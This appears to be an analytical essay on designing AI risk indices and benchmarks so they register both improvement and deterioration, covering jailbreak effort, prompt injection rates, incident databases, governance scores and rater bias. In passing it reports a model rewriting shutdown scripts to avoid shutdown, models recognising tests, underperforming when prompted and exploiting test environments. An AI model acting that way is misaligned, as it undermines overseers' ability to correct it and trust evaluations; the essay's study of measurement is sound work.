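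Gray Swan, which tests AI models for harmful capabilities, publishes a report on each model in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with a separate figure for each benchmark. It keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Because the results aren't averaged, an improvement on one benchmark stays visible, but readers get no single figure for total risk and have to decide how much each result matters.

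### Would an index show a documented gain?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one of the largest documented gains in safeguards. Experts at the institute, a government body, try to get models to fulfil malicious requests. For certain kinds of request, the effort they needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40.

Whether this gain would appear in an index depends on the indicator. If the indicator records only whether experts broke the safeguards, both models fail, because the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. If it records how many known jailbreaks a model resists, both models might already resist nearly all of them, leaving the score little room to rise. The gain would be obvious only if the indicator recorded how much effort it took to break the safeguards, preferably on a logarithmic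 scale, where a 40-fold rise and a 40-fold fall are changes of equal size.

How much the gain reduces risk depends on the attacker. Suppose one model takes 15 minutes to break and its successor takes 10 hours. If attackers give up after two hours on average, and the time they persist follows an exponential distribution, 88% will persist long enough to break the first model but fewer than 1% will persist long enough to break its successor. If they persist for 100 hours on average, the figures are almost 100% and 90%. One successful attacker could also publish the jailbreak, which others could then use in minutes.

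In Gray Swan's November 2026 results, a single jailbreak attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once against Google's model and a 51% chance against OpenAI's. An index based on one attempt would therefore show a fourfold difference between the models, while one based on 50 attempts would show less than a twofold difference. The number of attempts also affects how large a later improvement looks, and it affects the reversal of that improvement equally.

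Progress against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads, should be easier to register because testers already report the attacks' success rate. Suppose developers cut that rate from 40% to 20%. If this were one of six equally weighted tests, an index like the one from CAIS would improve by 3.3 points. In an index that multiplies failures by capability, the risk from these attacks would halve, but only if the agents had not become more capable. If hijacked agents could do twice as much damage as before, the index would not change. It would still measure risk accurately, but readers could not tell from it that fewer attacks were succeeding.

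Gains in one kind of safeguard shouldn't offset losses in an unrelated area. The UK AI Security Institute found that success rates on its tests of self-replication, a skill that could help an AI system evade human control, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Stronger refusals of malicious requests do little to stop a model from copying itself unprompted. An index that averaged safeguards across misuse and loss of control could therefore show falling risk while the danger of losing control grew. This is a good reason to report the two separately, as Concordia AI did in its headline for the first quarter of 2026.

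### The same model with and without safeguards

A score for safeguards also depends on whether testers add guardrails to the model. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 for a payment agreed in advance, but had no say in the tests or the findings. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases on its own and in 12% with additional guardrails. An index that multiplied capability by these failure rates would give the model a risk score more than three times as high without the guardrails.

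The model was substantially safer than its predecessor, and its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the leading proprietary and open-weight models in all five areas that Concordia AI tested. But Concordia AI stresses that lower capability doesn't necessarily mean lower risk in use, because people can run an open-weight model without external guardrails.

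An index maker could report the risk both before and after safeguards. In the DeepSeek assessment, guardrails improved the model's robustness against attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biological risks. With both figures, readers can see how much of the risk could return if the guardrails failed.

Safeguards can fail without any change to the model. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* lists three risks that leading companies are preparing for, based on their safety frameworks: misuse through their online services, misaligned models and theft of model weights. A thief who ran a stolen model would not face the filters on the company's service. The model's capability and its score on the official service would not change, so an index built from those two figures would miss the deterioration.

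Users can obtain an open-weight model without stealing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI wrote with the developer Z.ai, warns that users can remove a model's safety features by training it further and then distribute the altered version. Further training can also weaken safeguards by accident, even when the data is harmless. A developer can publish a safer version, but existing copies change only if the people running them choose to update. The original release's score therefore does not reflect deterioration after release, and a new release's score can overstate how much the risk has fallen.

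Risk also depends on more than capability and safeguards. Tse and colleagues estimate it along four dimensions: what the model enables, who might misuse it, where and how people deploy it, and how resilient society is. For example, the danger from AI-assisted cyberattacks would fall if hospitals and power companies fixed their software faster, and rise if more criminals started using the model, but the model's test results would be the same in both cases.

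### When a model recognises the test

Good test results are often weaker evidence than bad ones. A model that breaks a rule during a test clearly can break it and sometimes will, but a model that follows the rule may have done so only because it recognised the test.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest model in the early results of the CAIS dashboard. According to CAIS, Anthropic's own safety audit found the model measurably safer than earlier ones, but also noted a tendency toward evaluation awareness, meaning that it could recognise when it was being tested. Some of the measured improvement may therefore have come from the model being better at recognising tests.

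A model would have to recognise tests very often for recognition alone to explain a large improvement in its results. Suppose one model breaks a rule in 40% of test scenarios and its successor in 4%. If both were equally prone to this behaviour and the old model never recognised the tests, the new one would have to recognise the test and behave well in 90% of the cases where it would otherwise have broken the rule. A model can also suspect a test without changing its behaviour, so at least part of such an improvement may be real. Test recognition should not be ruled out as an explanation, though. Concordia AI saw frequent test awareness on some standard benchmarks in its DeepSeek assessment, including one on resistance to shutdown, and advises care in interpreting those results.

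We can use Bayes' rule to work out the effect on what a reviewer should believe. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is unsafe. Assume that an unsafe model recognises half of all tests and behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 60% of the tests it mistakes for real use, so it misbehaves in 30% of tests overall. Assume also that a safe model appears to misbehave in 2% of tests because of test errors.

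| Result | Chance that the model is unsafe, if it never recognises tests | Chance that the model is unsafe, if it recognises half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% | 50% |
| After a bad result | 97% | 94% |
| After a good result | 29% | 42% |

Test awareness barely weakens a bad result as evidence but removes more than half of a good result's value as evidence. A score that follows the reviewer's beliefs should therefore worsen by 44 points after a bad result and improve by only 8 after a good one. This difference comes from the evidence, so moving the score equally in both directions would be a mistake.

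Such a score still doesn't move towards higher risk on average. In this example, 84% of tests have a good result and 16% a bad one, so the many small improvements exactly offset the few large deteriorations. The possibility that the model recognised the test justifies giving a good result less weight, but not ignoring it. If reviewers ignored good results, their estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe would rise after every bad result and never fall. The first test alone would raise it by an average of 7 percentage points.

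Tests of dangerous capabilities have a similar problem. A high score shows that a model has a skill, but a low one may mean that it held back or refused the task. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, but had seen no evidence that they do so spontaneously. It also acknowledges that it may generally underestimate models' capabilities. High scores can mislead too. Concordia AI noticed that models in its tests had some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem, which would make them look more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than they are.

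Incidents can prompt a developer to raise its own risk estimate. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for hazards such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low". The company cited recent incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models had carried out during internal tests. If a model often suspects that it is being tested, good test results would be weak evidence for returning the rating to "very low". A long period of heavy internal use without another such incident would be stronger evidence, if the company's monitoring could detect one.

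## Counting incidents and counting laws

Incident databases record harms that happened, not harms that someone prevented, so they rarely register a long period without an accident. Index makers count a law or policy when a government adopts it, but seldom remove it when nobody enforces it. As AI spreads, incident counts therefore tend to show deterioration, while policy counts tend to show improvement.

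The responsible AI chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index includes both kinds of count. It reports 362 AI incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and a fall from 24% to 11% in the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy. Greater use of AI can raise the number of incidents even if each use becomes safer, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI is becoming more dangerous. A company can also adopt a policy that its staff ignore, so wider adoption may not mean that companies are getting AI under control.

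### How an event becomes an incident

The incident figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection launched in 2020 that relies on human editors. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists what editors look for: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm or near harm that probably wouldn't have occurred in the same way without that system. At least one source must support the account, but nobody has to prove it, because the database records public allegations.

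Near harm is the only category that could include prevented accidents, but the rule excludes most of them. Editors record an event if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because then a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

Suppose a manufacturer's robots malfunction dangerously 100 times a year, and each time they either injure someone or stop only because a worker intervenes. If all these events become public, the database gains 100 incidents. The manufacturer then adds an automatic shutdown that catches 90% of malfunctions, and the yearly count falls to 10. A yearly count can therefore register improvement. But if the number of robots also grows tenfold, there are 1,000 malfunctions a year, and the count returns to 100 because the database doesn't include the 900 that the shutdown catches.

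Editors date an incident by when the harmful event occurred, and use the date of a lawsuit or news report only if they can't establish that. They attach later lawsuits and investigations to the original incident instead of counting them again. This makes the dates more meaningful, but the totals for past years keep growing as editors find older cases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026, with their dates. Of the first 122, 47 occurred before 2026, including 37 in 2025. Those 37 alone would raise the 2025 total from 362 to 399. The newest year is always the least complete, so a fall at the end of the series may only mean that editors haven't yet found all of that year's incidents.

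The total also depends on where editors look. The database gained 109 incidents from February to April 2026 and 148 in the following three months, an increase of about a third. But at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed manipulated videos around an election there and then searched local coverage for earlier cases. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what he researched, not how often harm occurred.

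The OECD's monitor uses language models instead of editors. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day into incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which plausibly could; and unrelated events. The OECD puts the daily number of incidents and hazards at about 10 in one place and 30 in another. It adopted this method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older events, so comparisons across that date may mix two methods.

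The monitor adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. The monitor could therefore count one scandal several times if it leads to an arrest, a trial and a verdict.

Good news can also raise the total. In September 2026, the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, listed New York's shutdown of 12 deepfake pornography sites as an incident. It listed an agreement between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development as a hazard, and a separate entry for the same day covered industry leaders' calls for a slowdown. In October, it listed a US judge's ruling against warrantless police searches of AI-collected licence plate data as an incident. Both incidents involved real harm, since the sites had about 1,200 victims and the search violated a driver's rights. But these entries might not exist if the police and courts had done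 nothing, so stricter enforcement can increase the count while reducing the harm.

### More use, more coverage or more harm

Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, and Stanford HAI's figures imply a rise of 55% in 2025. The OECD's monitor has much higher numbers, with a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. Three things can cause such a rise:

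reported incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

In the example below, reported incidents double while use triples. The last column shows what the same count would mean if journalists and editors also found a larger share of the harms.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, same reporting | Year 2, better reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 1 billion | 3 billion | 3 billion |
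| Share of harms reported | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Reported incidents | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,333 |
| Harms per million uses | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The reported count is 200 whether or not reporting has improved. If reporting is unchanged, twice as many harms occur, although each use has become a third safer. A headline about the doubling would give the correct total but a false impression of the technology's safety. If reporting has improved, total harm has risen by only a third and each use is 56% safer.

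For the real figures, harm per use fell in 2025 if the product of use and the share of harms reported grew by more than 55%. Nobody has published a measure of use that would settle this. ComplexDiscovery presents the incident counts alongside two other figures from the AI Index: generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, and 88% of surveyed firms use AI. But these figures measure how many people and firms use AI, not how much they use it. A firm that goes from ten queries a day to ten thousand still counts once, and a share of 88% can rise by only 12 more percentage points.

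The effect of media coverage is just as hard to isolate. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which suggests that part of the rise in the count comes from greater interest in AI. But this share would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI investment while the number of harms stayed the same. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds that some themes are getting a growing share of the coverage in the monitor and others a shrinking share.

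Shifts in attention can also create false improvements. An analysis published by the AI Incident Database found that robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robot incidents then dropped sharply, apparently because journalists had turned to other subjects, while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing. Someone looking only at the counts might have concluded that robots had become safer.

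Atherton and McGregor advise researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure, meaning how much people use or encounter the system. Aviation uses passenger miles. According to the AI Incident Database, which holds up aviation as a model, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. If people had flown 20 times as many miles as in 1970, that rate would mean about a quarter as many deaths. Among AI systems, robotaxis come closest because their operators can count miles. Chatbot companies know how many conversations take place, but there is no agreed unit of exposure, and a conversation about a recipe doesn't carry the same risk as one with a suicidal teenager.

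### The Doomsday Clock and the AI Safety Clock

Symbolic clocks avoid the problem of counting because their keepers decide what matters. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a US magazine founded by researchers who had worked on the atomic bomb, introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947 to show how close humanity was to destroying itself. The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, set the time until his death in 1973. Its Science and Security Board now discusses recent events, consults a board of sponsors that includes Nobel laureates, and agrees on a time without using a formula.

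IMD, a Swiss business school, launched a similar clock, the *AI Safety Clock*, in September 2024. It represents the risk from AI systems that match human abilities and act outside human control. The table lists every setting of the Doomsday Clock up to January 2026 and of IMD's clock up to March 2026.

| Clock and period | Minutes to midnight (year set) | Moves towards midnight | Moves away |
|---|---|---|---|
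| Doomsday Clock, 1947–1972 | 7 (1947), 3 (1949), 2 (1953), 7 (1960), 12 (1963), 7 (1968), 10 (1969), 12 (1972) | 3 | 4 |
| Doomsday Clock, 1974–1991 | 9 (1974), 7 (1980), 4 (1981), 3 (1984), 6 (1988), 10 (1990), 17 (1991) | 4 | 3 |
| Doomsday Clock, 1995–2012 | 14 (1995), 9 (1998), 7 (2002), 5 (2007), 6 (2010), 5 (2012) | 5 | 1 |
| Doomsday Clock, 2015–2026 | 3 (2015), 2½ (2017), 2 (2018), 100 seconds (2020), 90 seconds (2023), 89 seconds (2025), 85 seconds (2026) | 7 | 0 |
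| AI Safety Clock | 29 (September 2024), 26 (December 2024), 24 (February 2025), 20 (September 2025), 18 (March 2026) | 4 | 0 |

The Doomsday Clock has moved towards midnight 19 times and away from it 8 times. The total matches the 27 resets reported by ITWeb, a South African technology news site, although the site also repeats a tally of 18 moves towards midnight.

The moves away from midnight have been larger, averaging 3.75 minutes, compared with 1.9 for moves towards it. Several followed arms agreements. The keepers added five minutes in 1963 after the treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and three in 1988 after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. They added seven in 1991, the largest change in the clock's history, when the two countries signed a treaty to cut their long-range weapons and the Cold War was ending. A symbol based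 on judgement can therefore register a large improvement when its keepers see one.

The Doomsday Clock can also miss a deterioration. It was set at 7 minutes to midnight in 1960 and at 12 in 1963, and neither setting reflected the Cuban Missile Crisis, which began and ended between them in 1962.

The hand of the Doomsday Clock moved seven times in each direction through 1991, but since then it has moved twelve times towards midnight and only once away. The world may have become more dangerous. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and the clock's keepers moved the hand forward in 2002 and 2020. But they have also widened what the clock covers. Since 2007 they have considered climate change as well as nuclear weapons, and the 2026 statement also cites AI. An arms agreement that would once have moved the hand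 back may now have to outweigh bad news in several other areas. Both explanations could be true, and the clock's settings alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

IMD's clock has moved four times, each time towards midnight. IMD (2025) described the four-minute move in September 2025 as the largest since the launch, and IMD (2026) attributed the latest two minutes to a mismatch between rapidly expanding capabilities and oversight. Four moves are too few to show a bias. If moves in either direction were equally likely, all four would be towards midnight about 6% of the time, and moves towards midnight were more likely in a period when AI systems became much more capable.

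The design of IMD's clock makes a move back difficult. IMD assesses how sophisticated AI is, how independently it acts and how well it can affect the physical world. None of these is likely to decline, so any improvement would have to come mainly from regulation and company policies. Michael Wade, who directs the IMD centre responsible for the clock, says effective regulation could "slow down or even reverse the clock's progress". In its March 2026 assessment, IMD noted that the EU had begun to enforce its AI law, but also cited US pressure on AI companies to remove safeguards from their models.

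IMD tracks over 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds and combines the results with expert opinion, but its description of the method gives no rule for converting these inputs into minutes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the clock would have moved more than two minutes without the EU's law. The Doomsday Clock has no published rule either, but its past moves at least show that its keepers are willing to turn it back in response to an agreement.

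### What would lower a government's score

A yearly count of laws passed does not show when a government undoes its AI policy by repealing it, failing to enforce it, or letting the institutions that carry it out decay. For example, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, the number of orders issued in 2023 stayed the same. If the index makers find laws by searching for the words "artificial intelligence", a law that repeals an AI rule can even increase the count.

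The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, shows how hard it is to score legal changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers its changes to the AI Act more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time. A count of adopted laws would still include the Act and might add the Omnibus as a second law. However, Raposo objects to the Act because it demands too much of high-risk AI systems. People who share that view wouldn't regard weaker requirements as a deterioration, so index makers first have to decide what good regulation is.

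The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, measures how prepared governments are to use AI in public services. In the 2024 edition, a government got 100 points for a published national AI strategy, 50 for one in preparation and 0 for none. That one indicator made up a whole dimension, one of four under government, which was in turn one of three equally weighted pillars. Publishing a strategy therefore raised the total score by:

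100 × 1/4 × 1/3 ≈ 8.3 points

Withdrawing the strategy would subtract the same 8.3 points, so the arithmetic is symmetric. But governments seldom withdraw a strategy. They are more likely to stop funding it or forget about it, which would leave the indicator at 100.

Weaker institutions could lower the score, because Oxford Insights also used the World Bank's indicator of government effectiveness. That indicator had much less influence than the strategy because it shared its dimension with other indicators. Oxford Insights restructured its index in 2025, so the 8.3 points apply only to the earlier design.

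The Global Index on Responsible AI goes further in looking for evidence of action. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa released the first edition in 2024. Researchers in 138 countries collected evidence in 19 areas, such as children's rights and protection for workers. In each area they looked separately for government frameworks, government actions and the work of other groups, such as universities and charities. The makers also adjusted the scores using outside data on the quality of each country's institutions.

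Repealing a law should lower this index once researchers recheck the frameworks, and weaker institutions can lower it through the adjustment. The effect of not enforcing a law is less certain. The first edition used evidence from a two-year period ending in November 2023. If each edition covers only a new period, a government that stops acting will lose the points for its earlier actions. But a training course for officials can count as an action even if nobody enforces the rules they learned. To detect the lack of enforcement, researchers would need evidence such as inspections, fines and court decisions, which many governments don't publish.

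### Credit for what companies document

Company promises raise the same problem. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary AI commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights from theft. These commitments remained in place when the executive order was revoked. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators and scored each company on evidence available by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

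A company earned a point only if the researchers found its own public documents showing that it had done what the indicator described. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, so a company could keep a promise and still score zero for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider it fair to require public evidence because the commitments themselves were so public.

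The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had poor security, but a company can also have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves, and some of the 11 largely don't develop their own models. If all 11 had doubled their security spending without writing about it, they would still have scored zero.

The rule also hides bad conduct. Suppose a newspaper reveals that a company has dismissed the team it had publicly described as responsible for handling insider threats. The researchers couldn't use the article, so the company would keep its point unless its own documents also changed. The score would respond poorly to conduct in either direction, but a company has more reason to publish a new document than to announce that an old one no longer applies.

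Wang and colleagues have scored the companies only once, so there is no record of how the scores change. They searched for anything the companies had done since the start of 2023. If a second edition kept that starting date, a company could gain points by finally describing something it did three years ago.

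## How to build and test an index that can move both ways

Index makers can prevent some of these faults by stating, before they collect evidence, what would raise each score and what would lower it. Risk managers in other industries already work in this order. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that an organisation first sets criteria for how much risk is acceptable, then compares its risks with them. They also find no stable scientific consensus on the most advanced AI, so makers of an AI index should expect to revise their criteria.

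*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 AI safety tests and finds that 66% don't explicitly specify the risks they uncover. If the makers of a test haven't named the risk, nobody can say which result would show that it had fallen.

### Indicators with a way up and a way down

One indicator might cover outside audits of a company's safety practices. The index's makers could publish a scale like this one and give each company the highest score for which it has the evidence.

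| Score | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 25 | A published commitment to a yearly audit |
| 50 | The name of the auditor and the terms of access |
| 75 | A finished audit, with the auditor's own summary |
| 100 | A finished audit, with full findings and proof that the company fixed the problems |

A commitment counts while it is in force, and an audit counts for 12 months. A company that lets its audits lapse therefore drops from 75 to 50, even if no journalist notices, and regains the 25 points when it resumes them. Safety incidents need a time limit too. The index's makers may want a longer limit for serious incidents, but they should choose it before they know which company it will affect.

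The Future of Life Institute already publishes recommendations for each company, but it doesn't say how much following them would raise a grade. Its reviewers can add a short justification to each grade. The institute could also ask them to name one finding that would raise the grade next time and one that would lower it.

A scale also needs room at both ends. According to Semafor, SaferAI's scale runs from 0% (a company's framework doesn't mention the practice) to 100% (exemplary measures), so even the leading companies can still improve. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety test that its makers update over time, has less room at the top. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 because moderation systems blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. The models could become much safer or more dangerous without changing that score. Testing each model with and without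 moderation would show either change.

A yes/no indicator can register smaller changes if an index's makers split it into elements. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which rates large companies on sustainable development, scores each element of an indicator as 0 or 1 and weights the elements equally. An indicator with ten elements can therefore rise or fall by a tenth at a time. The alliance chose this method partly because it is easy to automate and repeat.

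The choice of metric can even reverse the direction of a change. On the benchmark R-Judge, a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) worked out what a model would score if it called every record unsafe. If π is the share of records that really are unsafe, then

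F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so a model that calls every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. If one of them lost that ability and called everything unsafe, its F1 would rise, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, would fall to 0.5, no better than guessing. Index makers can catch such faults by calculating what a useless model or an empty policy would score on every indicator.

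Index makers should pair each indicator that counts harm with one that measures exposure or prevention. In the earlier example, a manufacturer's robots caused 100 incidents a year both before and after it added an automatic shutdown, because it had ten times as many robots afterwards. A second indicator that measured the share of malfunctions the shutdown caught would have risen from 0 to 90%. The manufacturer would have to supply that figure and has a reason to exaggerate it, so the index makers should ask for logs or arrange tests with planted faults.

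An indicator of promises also needs to be paired with an indicator of follow-through. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists one indicator for safety commitments, based on lists of signatories, and another for disclosure of how signatories have carried them out, based on progress reports. A signatory that stops reporting can lose credit on the second indicator while keeping it on the first. Progress reports are still documents, so an index also needs evidence of what signatories do.

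Finally, reviewers should need the same confidence to raise a score as to lower it, even if they don't find good and bad news equally believable. Suppose the index's makers set that level at 80%. A company's announcement that it has improved might leave reviewers only 60% sure, while its admission of a failure might leave them 95% sure, so only the admission would change the score. An outside audit could make them more than 80% sure of either an improvement or a failure.

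Some procedures break this rule without mentioning proof. EcoVadis, which rates companies on sustainability, used to consult some clients during an assessment if their score had dropped sharply. Its *Methodology Updates Q2 2026* (2026) ended this practice for clients with fewer than 50,000 employees. If only a fall leads to a consultation, companies can get undeserved falls corrected, but nobody looks for undeserved rises. An index maker should review large changes in both directions or in neither.

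### Totals that readers can take apart

When index makers publish every indicator score beside the total, readers can see which indicators changed the total. The scorecard of White House commitments by Wang and colleagues also gives a reason for each point. Scale AI, for example, missed the point for reporting safety evaluations because the researchers found that it had evaluated other developers' models but not its own product, Donovan. In a second edition, readers could check for evidence that Scale AI had since evaluated Donovan.

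Capability and safeguards need separate scores because one is a poor guide to the other. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous abilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. A risk monitor could also show the current value beside its past peak, so that readers can see when risk has fallen.

Each score also needs a margin of error. Transparency International scores a country in its Corruption Perceptions Index only if at least three sources cover it, and publishes a confidence interval with each score (*Short Methodology Note*). The World Bank also publishes tables showing which changes in its governance scores are statistically significant.

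The same rule would have removed most of the arrows from the AI Safety Index. The rough standard error of 0.18 for the difference between two editions gives a 95% margin of 1.96 × 0.18, or about 0.35 points. In Summer 2026, only xAI's and DeepSeek's scores changed by more than that, so OpenAI and Z.ai would have lost their downward arrows and Meta its upward one. In Winter 2025, Z.ai and DeepSeek would have received upward arrows. Even with this rule, if none of the eight companies had changed and their errors were independent, about a third of editions would show at least one false arrow.

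Wider margins also hide more real changes. The makers can partly offset this by comparing scores over two or three editions, since an improvement too slow to exceed the margin in six months may exceed it in 18.

### Keeping a series together when the method changes

Overlap scoring means scoring the same cases under both the old and the new method. In this example, an index changes its method between two editions, and company D leaves while company E joins.

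| Company | First edition, old method | Second edition, old method | Second edition, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 66 | 52 |
| B | 50 | 54 | 42 |
| C | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| D | 70 | | |
| E | | | 23 |
| Average of A, B and C | 50 | 55 | 43 |
| Average of all companies scored | 55 | | 38 |

A, B and C improved by 5 points under the old method, but the stricter new method then subtracted 12. D's departure and E's arrival each lowered the average by another 5, so a headline based on the last row would report a fall of 17 points. The middle column is needed to separate the improvement from the effect of the stricter method.

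The makers should compare the third edition's scores with the second edition's scores under the new method. If they want one long series, they could subtract 12 points from the old averages, but not from each company's old scores, because the new method lowered company A's score by 14 points and company C's by only 10.

*AIR-BENCH Live* used overlap scoring for its update. It tested 14 models on both the 2024 prompts and the new ones, with the same AI judge and scoring rule. Scores were 0.06 lower on average on the new prompts, but DeepSeek V3.2 dropped by 0.20 and the two models with perfect scores did not drop at all. Without this comparison, an index that joined the two versions would have recorded a deterioration at DeepSeek that came only from harder questions.

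The index should also keep the same sources from one edition to the next, or at least overlapping ones. The World Bank warns that if it dropped sources, a country's score could change just because they were missing.

### What coder corrections can fix

Scores can also change because different people assign them. V-Dem has the most developed methods for this problem, which Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) describe in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*. Like Fariss's model of human rights scores, theirs uses thresholds, but each coder has personal ones and sees the true state of a country with some error. The probability that a coder gives a score of k or lower is:

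P(score ≤ k) = F((τ − z) / σ)

Here z is the country's true level, τ is the coder's threshold for scoring above k, and σ is the typical size of the coder's errors. F uses the normal curve to turn the result into a probability. Suppose z and σ are both 0.5. A strict coder with a threshold of 1 will give a score of k or lower 84% of the time, and a lenient coder with a threshold of 0 will do so 16% of the time. A simple average would depend heavily on which of the two coders V-Dem had recruited.

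To estimate the thresholds, V-Dem needs cases that several coders have scored. Most of its experts know only one country, so it uses anchoring vignettes. These are fixed descriptions of imaginary countries, with no names or dates, that experts on any country can score. Because every expert reads the same facts, differences in their scores reflect different standards or mistakes rather than different knowledge. V-Dem combines vignettes with several other methods.

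| Method | How V-Dem uses it | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring vignettes | Experts who agree to take part score fictional cases, usually for a fifth of their questions | Differences in strictness between experts on different countries |
| Scoring several countries | About 600 experts, 12% of the total, score 2.5 countries each on average | The same differences, using real cases |
| Overlapping periods | Experts on the 19th century also score about 20 later years | Jumps where one group of experts takes over from another |
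| Scoring selected past years | Experts recruited since 2020 also score 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 | New experts' habit of judging only by recent decades |
| Measurement model | Estimates each expert's thresholds and typical error | Misleading averages, by adjusting for strictness and giving unreliable experts less weight |

Where the periods overlapped, many of the historical experts gave higher scores than their colleagues for the same years, probably because they were used to less democratic times. V-Dem shifts the starting estimates for these experts' countries to compensate. Without the overlap, the change of experts could have looked like a deterioration around 1900.

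Pemstein and colleagues also tested a correction for V-Dem that assumed each year resembled the one before, but it made matters worse. The models rated Germany clearly too favourably on political killings during the Holocaust, because the good years after the war pulled its scores up. An AI index that smoothed its scores in this way would understate both sudden reform and sudden collapse.

None of these methods removes a bias that all coders share. Suppose two coders score a fictional company 60 and 50. The second is 10 points stricter, so the index makers can correct for that difference when the two score a real company 70 and 60. A year later, both coders have become more suspicious of AI companies and score the same real company 65 and 55. The correction still removes the 10-point difference between them, but the company appears to have lost 5 points even if it has not changed.

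Pemstein and colleagues write that their model "largely assumes away" systematic biases that the thresholds don't cover. Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge that the model probably couldn't adjust if all of a country's experts became stricter at the same time.

Index makers could learn more by repeating vignettes in each edition. If all reviewers scored a fictional company lower than they had a year earlier, the written standard would have shifted. But reviewers might remember their old answers, and vignettes can't reveal a bias against real companies, such as distrust after a scandal.

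Blind rescoring also tests how reviewers grade real companies. The index's makers would remove the date from an old evidence file, mix it with the new ones and have the reviewers grade it again. If its average grade dropped from 2.3 to 2.0, stricter grading could account for about 0.3 points of any fall that year. This test is stronger than V-Dem's option to revise old scores, which almost no experts use. But reviewers who have always doubted good news will doubt it both times, so rescoring can't reveal a bias against improvement that was there from the start.

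### A test with mirrored evidence files

An index's makers can test for that asymmetry by showing reviewers the same change in both directions. They take a company that really changed, for example by introducing outside safety tests, and describe its practices before and after the change in separate files. They remove the company's name, all dates and anything else that reveals the true order.

Half of the reviewers then get the files in the true order and see an improvement. The others get them in reverse order and see a deterioration. Each reviewer grades both files. Reviewers in the first group recognise the change if they grade the second file higher than the first, and those in the other group if they grade it lower. Since both groups compare the same two files, the change is the same size in both directions. The health researchers who compared improving and deteriorating patients could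 not guarantee that the changes were equal in size.

Suppose reviewers recognise 84% of deteriorations but only 60% of improvements. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, the makers need n gradings in each direction, where a grading means one reviewer's judgement of one pair of files:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.72 × 0.28) + 0.842 × √(0.84 × 0.16 + 0.60 × 0.40)]² / (0.84 − 0.60)² ≈ 54

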